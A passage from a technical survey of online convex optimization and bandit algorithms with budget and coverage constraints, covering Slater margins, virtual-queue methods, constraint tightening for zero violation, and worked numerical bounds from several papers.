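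A shop with only a stock limit can also compute its margin from B and T before it opens. If it has promised to sell a minimum number of units, the margin may depend on demand, which it has yet to learn. For example, if the shop has ample stock and must sell 8,900 units, charging everybody the lower price meets the target with a margin of 0.01. But if only 88 percent of customers bought at that price, no policy would meet the target. The shop cannot rule this out without knowing the demand, so a guarantee has to assume the margin.

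*Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) studies how to choose whom to treat when a programme has a limited budget and must reach a minimum share of the population. It assumes separately that some policy meets both constraints and that some policy meets both with room to spare.

Agrawal and Devanur faced the same difficulty when they extended their method to general convex constraints. They assume that a policy in the shrunken set earns within Kε of the optimum, for some constant K. When the set always allows using less, scaling down the best policy proves this. But one of their applications is a sensor network in which every location needs a minimum number of successful readings, and scaling down the policy breaks that constraint.

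The stopping rule also fails. It ends play whenever a constraint does not hold, and the shop has not met its promise before the first sale, so play would end immediately.

### Where the proof uses the margin

Slivkins and his coauthors therefore let the learner play all T rounds and bound regret and violation separately. Before acting in each round, the learner sees some information about it, such as a description of the customer. They rescale the resources so that every limit equals B, and measure the margin as a share ζ of that limit. Some policy must use, in expectation, at most (1 − ζ)B of every packing resource and at least (1 + ζ)B of every covering resource. The margin per round is δ = ζB/T.

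The method is a game between two algorithms. The first picks actions based on reward minus weighted resource use. The second divides a fixed total penalty weight η among the resources, and gets a higher payoff when it puts the weight on a resource whose limit the first is breaking. Let R be their combined learning error, typically of order √T. The proof uses x̄, the average of the policies played, and has three steps.

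The first step shows that neither algorithm could have gained much by switching to a fixed choice, so the average policy and the average price are close to an equilibrium. The second step shows that x̄ earns nearly as much as the best allowed policy x*. Neither step uses Slater's condition.

The third step bounds the violation. If V is the largest violation by x̄ and ν the distance from equilibrium, then

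r(x*) − r(x̄) + (η/B)·V ≤ 2ν.

x̄ may earn more than x* by exceeding the limits. Without a margin, we know only that it earns at most 1 more per round, which gives V ≤ (1 + 2ν)B/η. With a margin, the multipliers sum to at most 1/ζ, so exceeding the limits by V adds at most V/(ζB) to the reward. When η = 2/ζ, this gain offsets at most half of the penalty (η/B)·V, and the remaining half gives V ≤ 4νB/η.

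With the margin, regret and violation are both of order R/δ, or √T if δ stays constant as T grows. Without the margin, the learner has to raise η as T grows to keep the violation down, but a larger η also magnifies its learning errors. The best compromise makes both regret and violation of order √(TR), or T^(3/4). Mahdavi and colleagues reached the same rate for the same reason.

The learner needs to know ζ, but not a policy that achieves it. Later work removes the need to know ζ. An earlier version of the theorem was much narrower because it required the optimal policy to have a margin, which is only possible if the constraints do not affect which policy is best.

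*Contextual Bandit-Based Decomposition of Network Slice Requirements under Cumulative Resource Budget Constraints* (2026) applies bandits to managing shared communication networks. It, too, needs Slater's condition only for its violation bound.

Even there, the margin is needed because the learner uses Lagrange multipliers. Agrawal and Devanur's optimistic learner solves for the best mixture directly and keeps both regret and violation at order √T without a margin, as long as some policy satisfies the constraints. But it must solve an optimization problem in every round, and Slivkins and colleagues found no good way to combine it with the regression methods they use to learn from descriptions of customers.

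### Zero violation with both kinds of limit

The 2024 version of the paper by Slivkins and colleagues adds a variant with zero violation, in its Appendix C. The learner plans to use at most (1 − ε)B of each packing resource and at least (1 + ε)B of each covering resource. To get the second limit from the same algorithm, the variant lowers the budget to (1 − ε)B everywhere and subtracts 2εB/T from each round's reported use of covering resources. It sets

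ε = 16TR/(ζB²).

If ε is at most ζ/2, the tightened problem keeps at least half of the margin, and the learner violates its limits by at most 16R/δ in total. This equals εB, exactly the amount by which each limit is stricter, so the cumulative violation of every true limit is at most zero after round T, with high probability. (The theorem states this for the smallest violation among the constraints, but the proof shows it for all of them.)

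The same mixing argument as before shows that the tightening reduces reward by at most εT/ζ = 16R/δ². The factor of 1/δ² arises because the base learner's violation grows as 1/δ and each unit of tightening reduces reward by up to 1/δ. For a constant margin, regret remains of order √T.

Even if R is just √T, with no constants or logarithms, the condition ε ≤ ζ/2 requires T ≥ 1,024/δ⁴. A margin of 0.5 needs 16,384 rounds, which is more than the shop has customers. A margin of 0.1 needs about 10 million, and a margin of 0.02 needs 6.4 billion. At these minimum horizons, the bound on the reward lost to tightening is still half of T, and reducing it to a quarter of T takes four times as many rounds.

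## Constant violation from a strictly feasible point (2016–2020)

In 2016 Yu and Neely answered the open question of Mahdavi and colleagues with an algorithm that keeps regret at order √T and violation below a constant that does not depend on T. The journal version is Yu and Neely (2020), *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and O(1) Constraint Violations*.

Yu and Neely keep the 2012 setting, in which the constraint functions are known, the losses are adversarial, and the learner may play any point of a simple set X₀, such as a box. They add Slater's condition, which requires some point x° in X₀ to satisfy g(x°) ≤ −δ for every constraint.

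### A price that reacts within a few rounds

For a single constraint, the algorithm keeps a virtual queue Q and repeats two steps:

Qₜ₊₁ = max{ −γg(xₜ), Qₜ + γg(xₜ) }

xₜ₊₁ = the point x in X₀ that minimizes ∇fₜ(xₜ)·x + γ[Qₜ₊₁ + γg(xₜ)]·g(x) + α‖x − xₜ‖²

The first term of the action rule favours points with a lower loss, judged by the latest gradient. The second puts a price on the constraint, and the third keeps the new point close to the old one. With several constraints, each has its own queue, and the second term becomes a sum. Yu and Neely set

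γ = T^(1/4) and α = ½(β² + 1)√T,

where β is the most that the constraint values can change per unit of distance. (It is unrelated to the β in the extension by Jenatton and coauthors.)

The weight on g(x) is max{0, γQₜ + 2γ²g(xₜ)}. It counts the latest constraint value g(xₜ) twice, once as past violation and once as a forecast for the next round. The queue update has an unusual lower limit, −γg(xₜ) instead of zero, which keeps this weight from going negative.

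The factor γ² is the step size for the dual variable. It equals √T, whereas the primal-dual learner from the first section used 1/√T. For T = 10,000 rounds, these step sizes are 100 and 0.01.

Suppose T = 10,000 and there is one constraint with slope 1, so that γ = 10 and α = 100. The queue is empty, the learner is 0.1 over the limit, and the loss has slope −1, so going further over would lower it. The constraint's multiplier jumps to 2·100·0.1 = 20, and the next point is (20 − 1)/200 = 0.095 lower, which removes almost all of the violation in one round. A gradient learner with a step size of 0.01 for both the point and the multiplier would have raised its multiplier to only 0.001 and moved about 0.01 further over the limit.

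### Why a long queue must shrink

As with the price in the first section, summing the updates bounds the violation:

Σₜ g(xₜ) ≤ Q_{T+1}/γ.

It is therefore enough to show that the queue stays short. The proof tracks half its square, whose change in one round is the drift. From the queue update,

½Qₜ₊₁² − ½Qₜ² ≤ γQₜg(xₜ) + γ²g(xₜ)².

If the queue is long and xₜ is well below the limit, the first term on the right is very negative and the queue shrinks. Nothing so far guarantees that xₜ is below the limit, so the argument compares xₜ with the strictly feasible point x°. The learner does not need to know x° and never plays it on purpose. Since x° was available when the learner chose xₜ, and xₜ minimizes the action rule, the rule's value at xₜ is no higher than at x°.

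At x°, the priced constraint contributes at most −δ times the price, which is a large negative number when the queue is long. The loss term and the distance term cannot make up for that, because both have fixed upper limits. Rearranging the comparison gives

γQₜg(xₜ) ≤ −γδQₜ + γ²δG + αR² + 2DR + γ²G²,

with these constants:

- G is the largest absolute value of g anywhere in X₀ (with several constraints, the largest length of the vector of their values).
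- R is the largest distance between two points in X₀.
- D is the steepest slope of any loss.

Substituting this into the drift inequality adds one more γ²G², so the drift is negative whenever

Qₜ > γG + (αR² + 2DR + 2γ²G²)/(γδ).

Above this threshold the queue must shrink. Below it, one round can lengthen the queue by at most γG, so the queue never exceeds the threshold by more than γG. Dividing this cap by γ and inserting the values of γ and α gives the bound on cumulative violation:

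Σₜ g(xₜ) ≤ 2G + [½(β² + 1)R² + 2G² + 2DR/√T]/δ.

(The theorem in the 2016 version has G², but its proof gives 2G².) The horizon cancels because α and γ² both grow as √T. Over a longer horizon, α makes the learner more resistant to moving, but the penalty per unit of constraint violation grows at the same rate.

If G, R, D and β all equal 1, the bound is about 9.5 for a margin of 0.4 and about 302 for a margin of 0.01. Only the term with D depends on the number of rounds T, and it shrinks as T grows.

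### A regret bound without δ

For the regret bound, Yu and Neely compare xₜ₊₁ with the best allowed point x* instead of x°. Since g(x*) ≤ 0 and the price is never negative, the priced term at x* is at most zero and drops out. The result is

Regret ≤ [½(β² + 1)R² + 2G² + ½D²]·√T,

or 350 over 10,000 rounds if all constants are 1. The margin does not appear in it, and the bound holds even if no strictly feasible point exists.

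The difficulty lies in the term γ²g(xₜ)² in the drift. With γ² = √T, it could add up to G²T^(3/2) over all rounds, far more than any useful regret bound. The forecast in the price removes it. Because the price counts the latest value twice, the comparison also contains −γ²g(xₜ)g(xₜ₊₁), and

g(xₜ₊₁)² − g(xₜ)g(xₜ₊₁) = ½[g(xₜ₊₁)² − g(xₜ)²] + ½[g(xₜ₊₁) − g(xₜ)]².

The first bracket telescopes when summed over rounds. The second is at most β²‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖² because g is the same function in both rounds. The distance term in the action rule is large enough to offset this because α contains β².

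Since δ affects only the analysis, the algorithm does not take it as an input. The learner needs T and β, and can compute β from the known constraint functions. The earlier algorithms by Mahdavi and Jenatton also needed D, which depends on losses the learner has not yet seen.

The inequality behind the regret bound also limits the violation when there is no margin. It shows that ½Q² is at most the amount by which the learner beats the benchmark, plus a term of order √T. The learner can beat the benchmark by at most DR per round, so the queue is at most of order √T, and dividing by γ gives a violation of order T^(1/4). With all constants equal to 1, this bound is √(2√T + 8), about 14 after 10,000 rounds and 45 after a million. When the margin is small, this bound is better than the constant one. At δ = 0.01, the constant bound of 302 becomes the smaller of the two only after about two billion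 rounds.

If the learner does not know T, it can restart the algorithm for runs of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, using the length of each run as the horizon. Regret stays of order √T. Each run can add a constant violation, so the total violation is of order log T. For example, 10,000 rounds take 13 runs.

Yu and Neely tested the algorithm over 5,000 rounds on a problem with two variables between −1 and 1 and three random linear constraints. The motivating example was the hourly scheduling of a power grid's plants under limits on fuel, labour and emissions. The algorithm had the lowest violation of the four they compared, and its regret was similar to that of Mahdavi and colleagues' algorithm. The experiment did not test small margins, because each constraint's slack at the corner (−1, −1) is the sum of three random numbers, two between 0 and 1 and one between 0 and 2, so the margin is usually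 above 1.

### From a constant to zero

Yu and Neely show how a learner that knows all the constants can choose γ and α to minimize regret for a given maximum violation. But no choice brings their violation bound below the positive constant 2G + (½β²R² + 2G²)/δ. With G = β = R = 1 and a margin of δ = 0.4, this constant is 8.25, not much less than 9.5.

A small tightening can remove the remaining violation. By the rule ε = V(T)/T, a constant violation requires a tightening of order 1/T. Suppose δ = 0.4, T = 10,000 and the constants are 1, and the algorithm runs on g(x) + 0.001 ≤ 0. The margin falls to 0.399, which raises the violation bound only slightly, to about 9.6. Over all rounds, the tightening adds up to 0.001·10,000 = 10, which exceeds that bound, so the cumulative violation of the true limit is guaranteed to be at most zero at the end of round T.

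By the mixing argument, tightening raises the benchmark's loss by at most (ε/δ)·DR per round. Over all rounds, this adds at most 10/0.4 = 25 to the original regret bound of 350. Over a million rounds, the learner would tighten by 0.00001, which would still add at most 25, while the original bound would grow to 3,500.

The extra regret is also constant, but it again grows as 1/δ² and is about 30,000 for a margin of 0.01. With that margin, the learner needs a horizon of about 120,000 rounds to keep at least half of it.

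The learner can run the algorithm without knowing δ, but needs δ to choose ε. Suppose it tightens by 0.001 because it believes the margin is 0.4, when the margin is really 0.01. The proof's upper bound on violation of the stricter limit is then about 338, and the tightening cancels only 10 of that. To guarantee zero violation, the learner needs a positive lower bound on the margin, and the closer this bound is to the true value, the less reward the learner gives up.

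Such a bound is easy to get in this setting. The constraint functions are known and convex, so the learner can solve a single convex optimization problem before the first round to find the point of X₀ where their maximum is smallest. A learner that has to discover the constraints as it goes cannot do this.

### When the constraints are random

The constant bound requires constraint functions that are fixed and observed exactly. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts the constraint in each round, consecutive constraint values differ even when the learner stays where it is, and the distance term cannot offset the resulting error in the price's forecast. Half the squared difference averages 0.01. Multiplied by γ² = 100, this adds 1 to the regret bound in every round, or 10,000 over 10,000 rounds. With constants of 1, regret cannot exceed 10,000 for any learner, so the bound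 is worthless.

Keeping the noise term at order √T requires a smaller γ, with γ² of order 1/√T, the step size of the ordinary primal-dual learner. With γ this small, the dual variable again takes many rounds of constraint violation to build up.

*Simultaneously Achieving Sublinear Regret and Constraint Violations for Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a similar queue for constraints that change over time. Its violation bound depends on V_g, the sum of the largest changes in the constraints from each round to the next. Without Slater's condition, the bound is of order √T or V_g, whichever is larger, and it is constant if the constraints change smoothly enough. Independent noise makes V_g grow in proportion to T, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for noisy constraints.

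In *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, Yu, Neely and Wei (2017) studied constraint functions that are drawn independently each round from an unknown distribution. The learner sees each round's functions only after acting. One example is routing in a wireless network whose link capacities vary from moment to moment. The benchmark must satisfy the constraints in expectation, and some point must do so with margin δ. The constraints drawn in some rounds may be impossible to satisfy.

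Their queue has the usual lower limit of zero and adds an estimate of what the latest constraint would be at the new point:

Qₜ₊₁ = max{ 0, Qₜ + gₜ(xₜ) + ∇gₜ(xₜ)·(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) }.

The action rule weights the loss by √T and the distance term by T. If we divide all the terms by √T, each unit of constraint violation raises the constraint's multiplier by 1/√T.

Comparing xₜ with the strictly feasible point over a single round no longer works, because the distance term alone puts the threshold at TR²/δ, and a queue that grows by a bounded amount per round may never get that long. Yu, Neely and Wei therefore compare over blocks of √T rounds. The distance terms largely cancel within a block, so TR² appears once per block instead of once per round, and the threshold falls to order √T/δ. Longer blocks would spread this term over more rounds but also let the queue grow more within each block, and √T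 balances the two effects.

A long queue now shrinks only on average, and a run of unlucky draws can still lengthen it. The paper proves a general lemma for such processes, which bounds the expected queue length by order √T in every round and gives a high-probability bound with an extra factor of log T. The violation also includes a term for the learner's movement, because the queue records estimates instead of actual constraint values. The learner moves by about 1/√T per round, so over T rounds this term is also of order √T.

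Regret and violation are therefore both of order √T in expectation and of order √T·log T with high probability. The constants are large. With one constraint, a margin of 0.4 and all other constants equal to 1, the bound on expected violation is about 820√T. A learner that breaks the constraint as badly as possible in every round has a violation of T, so the bound is uninformative until about 680,000 rounds. For fixed constraints, the corresponding bound was 9.5.

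Wei, Yu and Neely (2019), in *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints*, showed that the √T bounds do not require Slater's condition. They instead make the strictly weaker assumption that Lagrange multipliers exist and stay bounded when the losses are averaged over any window of √T rounds. If the learner chooses probabilities for d actions, a variant of the algorithm has bounds that grow only logarithmically with d.

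The weaker assumption allows equality constraints, which cannot have a Slater margin. The constraint h(x) = b is equivalent to h(x) − b ≤ 0 and b − h(x) ≤ 0 together, and no point satisfies both strictly. Tightening cannot help here, because making both limits stricter leaves no allowed point. In the paper's simulation, an equality constraint required five server clusters to share an internal budget in fixed proportions while the learner minimized electricity costs at New York market prices.

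For inequality constraints with a margin, tightening still leaves regret at order √T, because it adds only a term of that order. Kim and Lee (2023), in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, tightened the constraints in the 2017 algorithm by C/√t in round t. This brings the expected cumulative violation to zero after a fixed start-up period if C is large enough for the margin.

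## Tightening in bandits (2020–2022)

A bandit learner has to explore while keeping its costs under the limit. In *POND*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) showed that a small tightening still works while it does so. Their learner assigns arriving jobs to servers, as a call centre assigns calls to staff, without knowing how much reward each pairing brings. It must respect each server's capacity and budget, and may also have to give each server a minimum share of the work. The POND algorithm adds a fixed ε to every update of its virtual queues, an idea that comes from a method for controlling Internet congestion.

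If ε is a suitable constant divided by √T, and the margin δ is at least 4ε, regret is of order √T and the expected violation stays below a constant. In a simulation over 10,000 rounds, POND had a regret of 323, exceeded its capacity limits by 7 and stayed 35 below its resource limits. An explore-then-commit learner, which experiments for a while and then sticks to the policy that looks best, had a regret of 536 and exceeded the resource limits by 250. When POND was run without tightening in the same simulation, its violation grew as √T.

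With a fixed ε of this size, the learner must know T or restart with ever longer horizons, as in Yu and Neely's algorithm. A tightening that shrinks over time makes restarts unnecessary.

### The pessimistic-optimistic algorithm

Liu and colleagues built the 2021 algorithm that they tried on hospital data around such a tightening. At the start of each round, the learner sees a context, such as a patient's age and medical history, and the K costs that each action would incur, one per constraint. Each cost lies between −1 and 1 and already has the limit subtracted. The rewards are unknown, but the mean reward of each action in each context is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights.

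The algorithm repeats three steps:

r̂ₜ(j) = the highest mean reward of action j under any plausible weights, but at most 1

jₜ = the action with the highest r̂ₜ(j) − (1/Vₜ)·Σₖ Qₖ(t)·Wₖ(j)

Qₖ(t+1) = max{ 0, Qₖ(t) + Wₖ(jₜ) + εₜ }

Here Wₖ(j) is the kth cost of action j in the current round and Qₖ is the virtual queue for that cost. The first step uses LinUCB, a standard method that fits the weights to past rewards and draws a region around the fit that contains the true weights with probability 1 − 1/T. The optimistic estimate r̂ is the best case within this region. The queue update is pessimistic because it adds εₜ to the cost the learner incurred.

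Liu and colleagues set

εₜ = K^0.75·√(6/t) and Vₜ = δ·K^0.25·√(2t/3).

The algorithm weights the kth cost by Qₖ/Vₜ. Neither formula contains T, which affects only the size of the plausible region, and does so logarithmically. But Vₜ depends on the Slater margin δ, so the learner has to know δ.

With one constraint, the tightening starts at 2.45. No action has a cost below −1, so the queue grows in each of the first five rounds whatever the learner does. If the largest margin that any policy achieves is δ = 0.4, no policy meets the tightened constraint before round 38. From round 150 on, the tightening is at most δ/2, so the strictly feasible policy keeps at least half its margin.

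The constraint applies to the running total after every round, so the learner may not exceed the limit early and make up for it by round T. The regret bound compares the learner with a benchmark policy that only has to satisfy the constraint at round T, a looser requirement that cannot lower the benchmark's reward.

### Why the violation disappears

With a single constraint, summing the queue updates over the first τ rounds gives

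total cost ≤ Q(τ+1) − (ε₁ + … + ε_τ).

The tightening adds up to about 4.90√τ. The total cost is therefore negative if the queue grows more slowly than that.

To bound the queue, Liu and colleagues compare the learner with the strictly feasible policy, as Yu and Neely did. The costs in each round are fresh random draws, so this policy has an average cost of at most −δ whatever happened before. Once εₜ ≤ δ/2, the comparison shows that the expected change in ½Q² is at most

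−(δ/2)·Q + Vₜ + 1 + εₜ².

The term Vₜ appears because the learner may prefer another action for its reward. That reward is at most 1 and is weighted by Vₜ, while cost is weighted by the queue length. If the queue is longer than 4(Vₜ + 1 + εₜ²)/δ, it shrinks by at least δ/4 per round on average.

The largest term in this threshold is 4Vₜ/δ. Since Vₜ is proportional to δ, the margin δ cancels, leaving 3.27√t. The tightening can therefore outgrow the queue without depending on δ.

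The queue can still exceed the threshold by chance. A lemma from queueing theory limits this excess by bounding the expected exponential of the queue length, using the fact that the queue changes by at most 2 per round. For δ = 0.4, the lemma adds a constant of 443 to the bound on the expected queue length. The queue's possible growth during the first 150 rounds adds 210, and smaller terms add 23.

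The difference between 4.90√τ and 3.27√τ is 1.63√τ, which Theorem 1 of the paper rounds down to √τ. For K = 1 and δ = 0.4 the theorem then reads

expected violation after τ rounds ≤ max{ 0, 676 − √τ }.

The bound reaches zero after about 457,000 rounds. Without the rounding, the same proof gives about 170,000. Since no round can add more than 1 to the total, the bound gives no information about the first 650 rounds. With a margin of 0.1, the bound reaches zero only after about 26 million rounds, and this number grows as 1/δ⁴ for small margins δ.

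### The three parts of the regret

The regret bound also holds after every round τ. Its parts, again for one constraint and δ = 0.4, are:

- **Tightening.** By the mixing argument, the stricter limit lowers the benchmark's reward by at most εₜ/δ in round t, or 12.2√τ in total.
- **Drift.** The learner maximizes reward minus priced cost, so it gives up reward while it brings the queue down. Summing the drift over all rounds bounds this loss by another 12.2√τ. A one-off term of 60/δ³, or 938, covers the early rounds in which no policy meets the stricter limit.
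- **Estimation error.** The learner picks actions by optimistic estimates and earns the true rewards. The difference adds up to order d√τ, up to logarithmic factors, as it does without constraints.

The last part is usually the largest. Suppose four actions share no features, so d = 4. The violation bound reaches zero after 457,000 rounds. At that point the regret bound is about 142,000, or 0.31 per round, and estimation accounts for 124,000 of it.

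The terms that grow with √τ contain one factor of 1/δ, whereas the tightened method of Slivkins and colleagues loses up to order √T/δ² in reward. Liu and colleagues avoid the second factor of 1/δ in the tightening by making Vₜ smaller when the margin is small, which increases the weight that a given queue puts on the constraint.

### A run of the algorithm by hand

The two-action example from the section on the cost of tightening shows how cautious these settings are. The risky action has a cost of 0.9 and the safe one 0.1, the limit is 0.5, and the correct Lagrange multiplier is 1. Suppose the learner knows all rewards, so there is no estimation error.

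In round 1 the queue is empty and the learner plays the risky action. The queue jumps to 2.85, mostly because of the tightening, and the price rises to about 6. The learner then plays the safe action from round 2 to round 117. After that it alternates between the two actions in varying proportions, and the price stays near 1. The learner's total cost is above the true limit at the end of round 1 but not at the end of any later round.

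After 10,000 rounds, the queue is about 33 and the tightening has added up to 486. The learner has therefore spent about 454 less than its budget of 5,000 and earned about 5,546 instead of 6,000. A total tightening of 33 would have been enough to cancel the overspending. The rest guards against bad luck and errors that the proof must allow for but that do not occur in this example. With a million rounds instead of 10,000, the relative loss falls from 7.6 percent to about 0.8 percent.

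### Simulations with hand-set parameters

In the hospital simulation, Liu and colleagues set εₜ = 1/√t and Vₜ = 4√t instead of using the formulas from their theorem. Each ward had a capacity limit, a minimum share of patients and a limit on nursing resources, for a total of 18 constraints. For this many constraints, the theorem's formula would give a tightening of 21.4/√t.

The learner had low regret and no violation at the end of runs of 2,500 to 62,500 patients. In a representative run with 10,000 patients, the violations of the capacity, fairness and nursing constraints disappeared after 32, 50 and 54 rounds, respectively. The theorem's start-up period for the six capacity limits alone, with their margin of about 0.017, is about four trillion patients.

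The proof does not explain this quick success. With the hand-set values, the tightening sums to about 2√t, while the bound on the queue grows at least as fast as 16√t for any margin up to 1. The limits printed in the paper also leave no margin, because the third ward must take at least 17.5 percent of patients and may take at most 17.5 percent. To satisfy both limits, a learner would have to keep this ward's share at exactly 17.5 percent after every patient, which is impossible because patients cannot be split between wards. Either the simulation used slightly different limits, or the reported violations do not count each ward separately.

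Liu and colleagues also compared their algorithm with one from *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020). This algorithm, called OPB in the original paper and OPA by Liu and colleagues, requires an action the learner knows to be safe. In each round, it overestimates both rewards and costs, and picks the mixture of actions with the highest estimated reward among the mixtures whose estimated cost is within the limit. With high probability, every round's policy then has an expected cost within the limit.

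The test had four actions with mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and a cost limit of 0.5. Both algorithms satisfied the constraint. The algorithm by Liu and colleagues, with εₜ = 6/√t and Vₜ = √t set by hand, had much lower regret.

This comparison is a weak test of how the algorithms handle constraints, because no action has a mean cost above the limit. The best policy always plays the fourth action, whose mean cost is 0.3 below the limit. After 400 rounds the tightening is less than 0.3, so it no longer lowers the benchmark's reward. The two algorithms differ mainly in how much they explore. To compensate for overestimating costs, OPB multiplies its exploration bonus for rewards by 1 + 2/δ, where δ is the safe action's margin. Here that factor is 5, which may explain much of OPB's higher regret.

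*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) gives OPB a better regret bound, with a factor of 1 + (1 − r₁)/δ, where r₁ is the safe action's reward. The factor is 2.8 in the four-action test. As in the mixing bound, falling back on the safe action adds less regret when r₁ is high.

Pacchiano and colleagues had also tried lower limits, down to 0.2, and OPB's regret rose as the limit fell. At 0.2 the fourth action uses up the entire limit, so under a tightened limit the learner would have to replace it with the first action in some rounds, losing 3 units of reward for each unit of cost avoided. With the settings from the four-action test, the learner of Liu and colleagues would leave about 890 of a budget of 2,000 unused over 10,000 rounds and earn about 4,300 instead of 7,000, even if it knew all rewards.

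### Single runs and unseen costs

Theorem 1 limits the expected total cost, averaged over all possible runs. A single run can still end above the limit. A separate result in the paper bounds the probability of this after τ rounds by a term that shrinks as

exp(−δ√τ/(50K²)),

up to a constant factor.

This bound takes effect later than the one on the expectation. For one constraint and δ = 0.4, the proof needs about 16 million rounds, and by then the probability is below one in a trillion. The probabilities shrink so fast that even their sum over all later rounds is tiny, so a run very probably stays within its limit from then on. (The paper states that the required number of rounds grows as 1/δ², up to logarithms, but the constant in its proof grows as 1/δ⁴.)

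The main theorem also assumes that the learner sees the costs before acting. A hospital knows that sending a patient to a ward takes up one place there, but an advertiser may learn what a click costs only afterwards. Liu and colleagues' extension to unknown costs handles a single constraint and assumes that its mean cost, like the reward, is linear in known features. The learner estimates each action's cost from past observations and uses a value at the low end of the plausible range both to choose actions and to update the queue.

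The queue now records estimates that are probably too low, so the true total can be higher than the queue suggests. The tightening has to cover this as well:

εₜ = 4d·log(1+T)/√t.

The tightening adds up to 8d·log(1+T)·√τ. Of the 8 units, 1 offsets the bound on the queue and 5 offset the errors in the cost estimates. The remaining 2 eventually bring the violation bound to zero.

The start-up period is of order d²·log²(T)/δ⁴, so it now grows with the horizon T. With d = 4, δ = 0.4 and a horizon of ten billion rounds, the bound reaches zero after about 1.4 billion rounds.

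### Costs and rewards as unknown smooth functions

Zhou and Ji drop the assumption that costs and rewards are linear. They assume instead that the unknown functions f and g are smooth, so trying one action also gives information about similar ones. One of their examples is a cloud computing service that is allowed to exceed its target response time for a small share of jobs.

Their learner keeps a statistical model of each function, a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every action. In each round it forms estimates fₜ and gₜ from these models and plays the action with the highest fₜ(x) − φₜ·gₜ(x). Without tightening, it updates the price by

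φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + gₜ(xₜ)/V, cut off at 0 and at ρ.

The upper cutoff ρ must be at least twice the optimal Lagrange multiplier. If f lies between −B and B, this multiplier is at most 2B/δ, so ρ = 4B/δ is enough. With this cutoff and a step size 1/V of order 1/√T, regret and violation are both of order √T, times a factor that depends on how hard the functions are to learn. For linear functions of d variables, this factor is of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

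To reduce the violation to zero, Zhou and Ji replace gₜ(xₜ) in the dual variable's update with gₜ(xₜ) + ε. They describe this as a recipe, without a separate theorem or an explicit formula for ε. For the proof to carry over, the cutoff on the dual variable should also rise to 4B/(δ − ε), because the stricter problem has a margin of only δ − ε and its optimal dual variable can be larger.

### Which ways of exploring work

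Liu and colleagues rely on optimistic estimates. Zhou and Ji allow other exploration rules, such as Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the model in each round and acts as if it were the true one. In practice, it often does better than optimistic rules. Zhou and Ji prove their bounds for any rule that meets these requirements:

- With high probability, the true functions stay within a known multiple of the model's uncertainty around its predictions, for all actions and in all rounds.
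- The learner's estimates also stay within a known multiple of the uncertainty, except with probabilities that add up to at most a constant over all rounds.
- In every round there is at least a fixed positive probability that the estimates are optimistic about the best policy, giving it a reward at least as high and a cost at least as low as the true ones.

The last requirement keeps the learner from permanently ignoring the best policy because of a few bad observations. Optimistic rules satisfy this requirement in every round when the true functions lie within the plausible range.

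For Thompson sampling, Zhou and Ji show this only if the best policy always plays the same action. That excludes problems like the two-ward hospital, where the best policy mixes two actions to use up the limit. They therefore propose a rule that draws one random number per function in each round, multiplies it by each action's uncertainty, and adds the result to that action's prediction. Because all actions share the number, a single favorable draw makes the estimates optimistic for every action in the mixture.

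Random exploration weakens the guarantee considerably. The proof guarantees only a 0.27 percent chance that a draw is optimistic for both functions. Because this probability appears in a denominator, parts of the regret bound carry a factor of more than 700. The random rule still did well in all the experiments.

Zhou and Ji tested three versions of their algorithm on artificial functions, readings from 41 light sensors and prices of 29 stocks. They compared these versions with StageOpt and SGP-UCB, which try to keep every action safe and must start from a known safe action. The three versions had similar or lower regret, and every algorithm ended with zero cumulative violation.

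The new algorithms exceeded the limit in some individual rounds. On the artificial functions, they did so in at most 5 of 10,000 rounds. On the sensor data, the random rule exceeded it in 38 of 1,000 rounds on average and the optimistic rule in none. On the stock data, the random rule averaged 21 of 10,000 rounds and the optimistic rule 47.

Zhou and Ji do not report using tightening in these experiments, so the results are not evidence for it. The sensor experiment would be a weak test in any case. Its objective is to find the sensor with the highest average reading, and its constraint requires a reading of at least half the maximum, so a learner that looks for high readings will satisfy the constraint even without a penalty for violating it. The POND simulation is more informative because it ran the same algorithm with and without tightening.

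### Two ways to prove the violation bound

Zhou and Ji bound the violation with convex optimization instead of drift. Their starting point is an inequality that holds for every fixed price φ between 0 and ρ:

Regret + φ·Σₜ g(xₜ) ≤ E(φ).

Here E(φ) combines the estimation errors and the error from updating the dual variable. For a fixed margin, it is of order √T, apart from a factor that depends on how hard the functions are to learn. Setting φ = 0 gives the regret bound.

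For the violation, suppose the learner ends up V_T above the limit and set φ = ρ. Exceeding the limit can raise the total reward by at most V_T times the correct price, which is at most ρ/2. Regret is therefore at least −(ρ/2)·V_T, and the inequality leaves

V_T ≤ 2E(ρ)/ρ.

Slivkins and colleagues use the same idea in their game between two algorithms.

The convex proof handles random exploration because it keeps the errors in reward and cost together, as in a bandit problem without constraints. The drift proof treats them separately and needs the estimates to be optimistic at several steps, which Thompson sampling cannot guarantee. But the drift proof does not require capping the dual variable. With the growing Vₜ and shrinking εₜ of Liu and colleagues, it also covers every round after the start-up period, while Zhou and Ji's bound applies at the horizon used to choose the step size.

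Zhou and Ji also point out that drift proofs can have a gap when the learner must estimate costs. The queueing lemma requires the queue to shrink on average given its current length. To show this, a proof may use a small bound, such as 1/T, on the probability that the cost estimates are too high. But this probability is an average over all histories. A long queue may be more likely after histories in which the estimates went wrong, so the probability of an error given a long queue may be much higher than 1/T.

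Liu and colleagues take this step in the proof of their linear extension, but not in their main theorem, because there the learner sees the actual costs before it acts. Zhou and Ji describe a repair that first restricts the argument to runs in which every cost estimate stays within its plausible range. For those runs, they can show without averaging over histories that a long queue shrinks, and the violation bound holds with high probability.

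## Constrained reinforcement learning with zero or bounded violation (from 2021)

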